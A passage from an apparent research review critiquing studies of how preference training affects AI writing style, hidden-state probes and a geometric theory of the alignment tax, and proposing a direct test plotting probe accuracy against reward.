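Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that preference training isn't responsible for the narrow style of AI writing. The study describes 17 models but reports results for 13. It compares how often 24 features, such as headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appear in the models' writing and in human text. On average, the models used headers 169 times as often as the human texts and semicolons 3% as often.

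To test the effect of RLHF, Mahapatra compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The average overuse of these features rose by 1,194% in OLMo 2 1B, 174% in Llama 3.2 3B and 138% in Mistral 7B, and fell by 14% in Llama 3.1 8B. None of these changes was statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that RLHF doesn't make the narrowing worse.

The comparison can't support that conclusion because it includes no SFT-only versions. Mahapatra treats the two Llama pairs as isolating RLHF, but each compares a base model with one that has had all of its post-training. The lack of significance is also weak evidence. Headers alone account for about five sixths of the average for the tuned OLMo model, and when one feature dominates like this, a test can easily miss large changes.

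Mahapatra's explanation of the style is more convincing. All 15 prompts were requests for an explanation or analysis, and people also use more headers and lists in that kind of writing than in text generally. Part of the narrowing may therefore come from what users ask for.

### From narrower answers to blurred categories

The argument that narrower answers reveal blurred representations has three premises:

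1. Preference training makes a model's answers more alike.
2. The answers become more alike because the hidden states behind them do.
3. When hidden states become more alike, categories overlap more.

There is reasonable evidence that preference training makes answers more alike, but the effect ranges from almost nothing in Tülu 3 to much larger in other models. Most of this evidence concerns DPO or post-training as a whole.

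The claim that similar answers come from similar hidden states is much weaker. Suppose a model is choosing between gold and red as the colour of "fame", and gold's score is higher by 0.5. The model will choose gold 62% of the time, and two simulated people will disagree 47% of the time. If training multiplies the final table of weights by four, the difference in scores becomes 2. The model then chooses gold 88% of the time, and two simulated people disagree 21% of the time. Disagreement has fallen by more than half, though the hidden states are the same.

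Diversity is also the wrong measure of separability, because it depends on how much the answers to a single prompt vary, not on how much hidden states differ between prompts. A model that gave one fixed answer to every harmful request and another to every harmless one would have no diversity by this measure, but it would separate the two categories perfectly.

A model can give the same answer to both categories while representing them differently internally. In the study of bluffing and in Galatolo and Beloucif's small Qwen model, probes distinguished categories that the models' answers did not.

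Hidden states can become more similar without categories overlapping more if the gap between categories and the scatter within them shrink together. This may have happened to the partisan scores in Llama 3.1.

Some output measurements are better evidence than diversity because they compare categories directly. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) tested whether models give plausible sentences higher probabilities than implausible ones. Base and instruction-tuned models both did much better than chance, but instruction tuning sometimes made the difference less reliable. Tuning may have blurred the categories, or it may have made the model's probabilities depend more on style while its hidden states still distinguish plausible from implausible sentences as well as before.

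### Hidden states and answers measured together

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, tested both the internal representations and the written answers of seven models from the Qwen2.5 7B family, including base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They trained probes to identify the correct answer from the last hidden state of the problem, before the model had written anything. They also had each model solve the same problems in writing and checked its final answers.

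The table shows the largest improvement that any of the other models achieved over the base model, in percentage points.

| Task | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard logic puzzles, true or false | +2.05 | +30.05 |
| Long chains of deduction, true or false | +3.56 | +19.96 |
| Mathematics, true or false | +10.75 | +49.05 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | +12.05 | +54.25 |
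| Factual questions, true or false | +2.42 | +10.81 |

Written answers improved far more than the hidden states at the end of the problem did. Anyone who judged the models' internal representations by their written answers would greatly overestimate how much those representations had improved. Similarly, a large fall in the quality or diversity of answers might come with only a small change in the hidden states.

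The figures report only the largest gain on each task, so they would leave out a model whose probe accuracy fell. They therefore don't rule out that post-training sometimes makes representations worse. The probes also tested for correct answers, not categories such as truth or emotion, and the study doesn't separate preference training from other stages.

Zhang and colleagues used slightly more flexible probes than usual, which also adjust the model's input to a limited extent. To check that the probes weren't solving the problems themselves, they tested them on a model with random weights. They describe the results as close to guessing, which is true for most tasks, but the probes reached 55% to 57% on multiple-choice versions of the easier deduction problems, where guessing would give 25%.

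Another of their experiments shows that the text a model reads can affect probe accuracy more than the model's weights do. They gave the instruction-tuned model reasoning written by other models and then probed its hidden states. Its probe accuracy was closer to that of the model that wrote the text than to its own accuracy after its own reasoning. This supports the concern about probing each model on its own replies, since a difference between models may come from the text and not the weights.

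### A geometric theory of the tax

Young offers a mathematical account of how alignment could reduce a model's abilities. The theory treats alignment training as adding a small vector, δ, to the hidden states at one layer. Safety improves by the distance δ moves along a safety direction, and an ability such as reasoning improves by the distance it moves along a capability direction. The KL penalty limits the length of δ to a budget, B. If α is the angle between the two directions, the largest possible safety gain for a given change in capability is

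ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²)

where ΔS is the change in safety and ΔC is the change in capability. For a single capability, Young defines the tax rate as cos² α. It is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. With a budget of 1 and a tax rate of 0.25, training could improve safety by 0.87 without changing capability at all.

However, the tax rate doesn't show whether improving safety raises or lowers capability. The rate is 0.25 at angles of both 60 and 120 degrees, but using the whole budget for safety raises capability by 0.5 at 60 degrees and lowers it by 0.5 at 120. When the angle is close to zero, the equation gives ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability improve together, although Young writes that safety gains there reduce capability almost one for one. The equation gives that loss when the angle is close to 180 degrees.

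Young ran no experiments and lists several assumptions: safety and capability correspond to straight directions, the change in the hidden states is small, and the analysis covers average performance at one fixed layer. The theory also uses one average shift to represent the change on all texts.

The theory uses a single shift that moves all the categories together, so it rules out blurring by assumption. In this theory, a model can lose capability without its categories becoming less separable. To predict blurring, the theory would need to include how the shift differs between texts, which Young discusses only as a limitation.

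### The direct test

Researchers could test for the trade-off directly by training several copies of one SFT model with different values of β, the strength of the KL penalty. For each copy, they would measure the average reward of its answers and train new probes for categories such as truth, harmfulness and emotion. If polishing answers makes representations less faithful, probe accuracy should fall as reward rises.

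None of the experiments described so far plots probe accuracy against reward. Kim and colleagues trained models with DPO at five values of β between 0.01 and 0.5, and found that lower values generally improved preference accuracy but reduced benchmark scores. They didn't use probes. Elcock and colleagues measured distances between hidden states at several penalty strengths, but they trained their models on mathematics and programming, not preferences.

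The requirements for comparing training stages fairly also apply here, including giving every copy the same texts and using SFT copies that have moved equally far from the starting model.

Kim and colleagues' Llama model lost 5.42 benchmark points when trained on all the harmlessness pairs, but only 0.93 when trained on selected pairs, which also taught it the preferences better. Probing both versions would help show whether categories become harder to tell apart as benchmark scores fall or as the model learns people's preferences better. If they were harder to tell apart only in the version trained on all the pairs, learning the preferences would be an unlikely cause.
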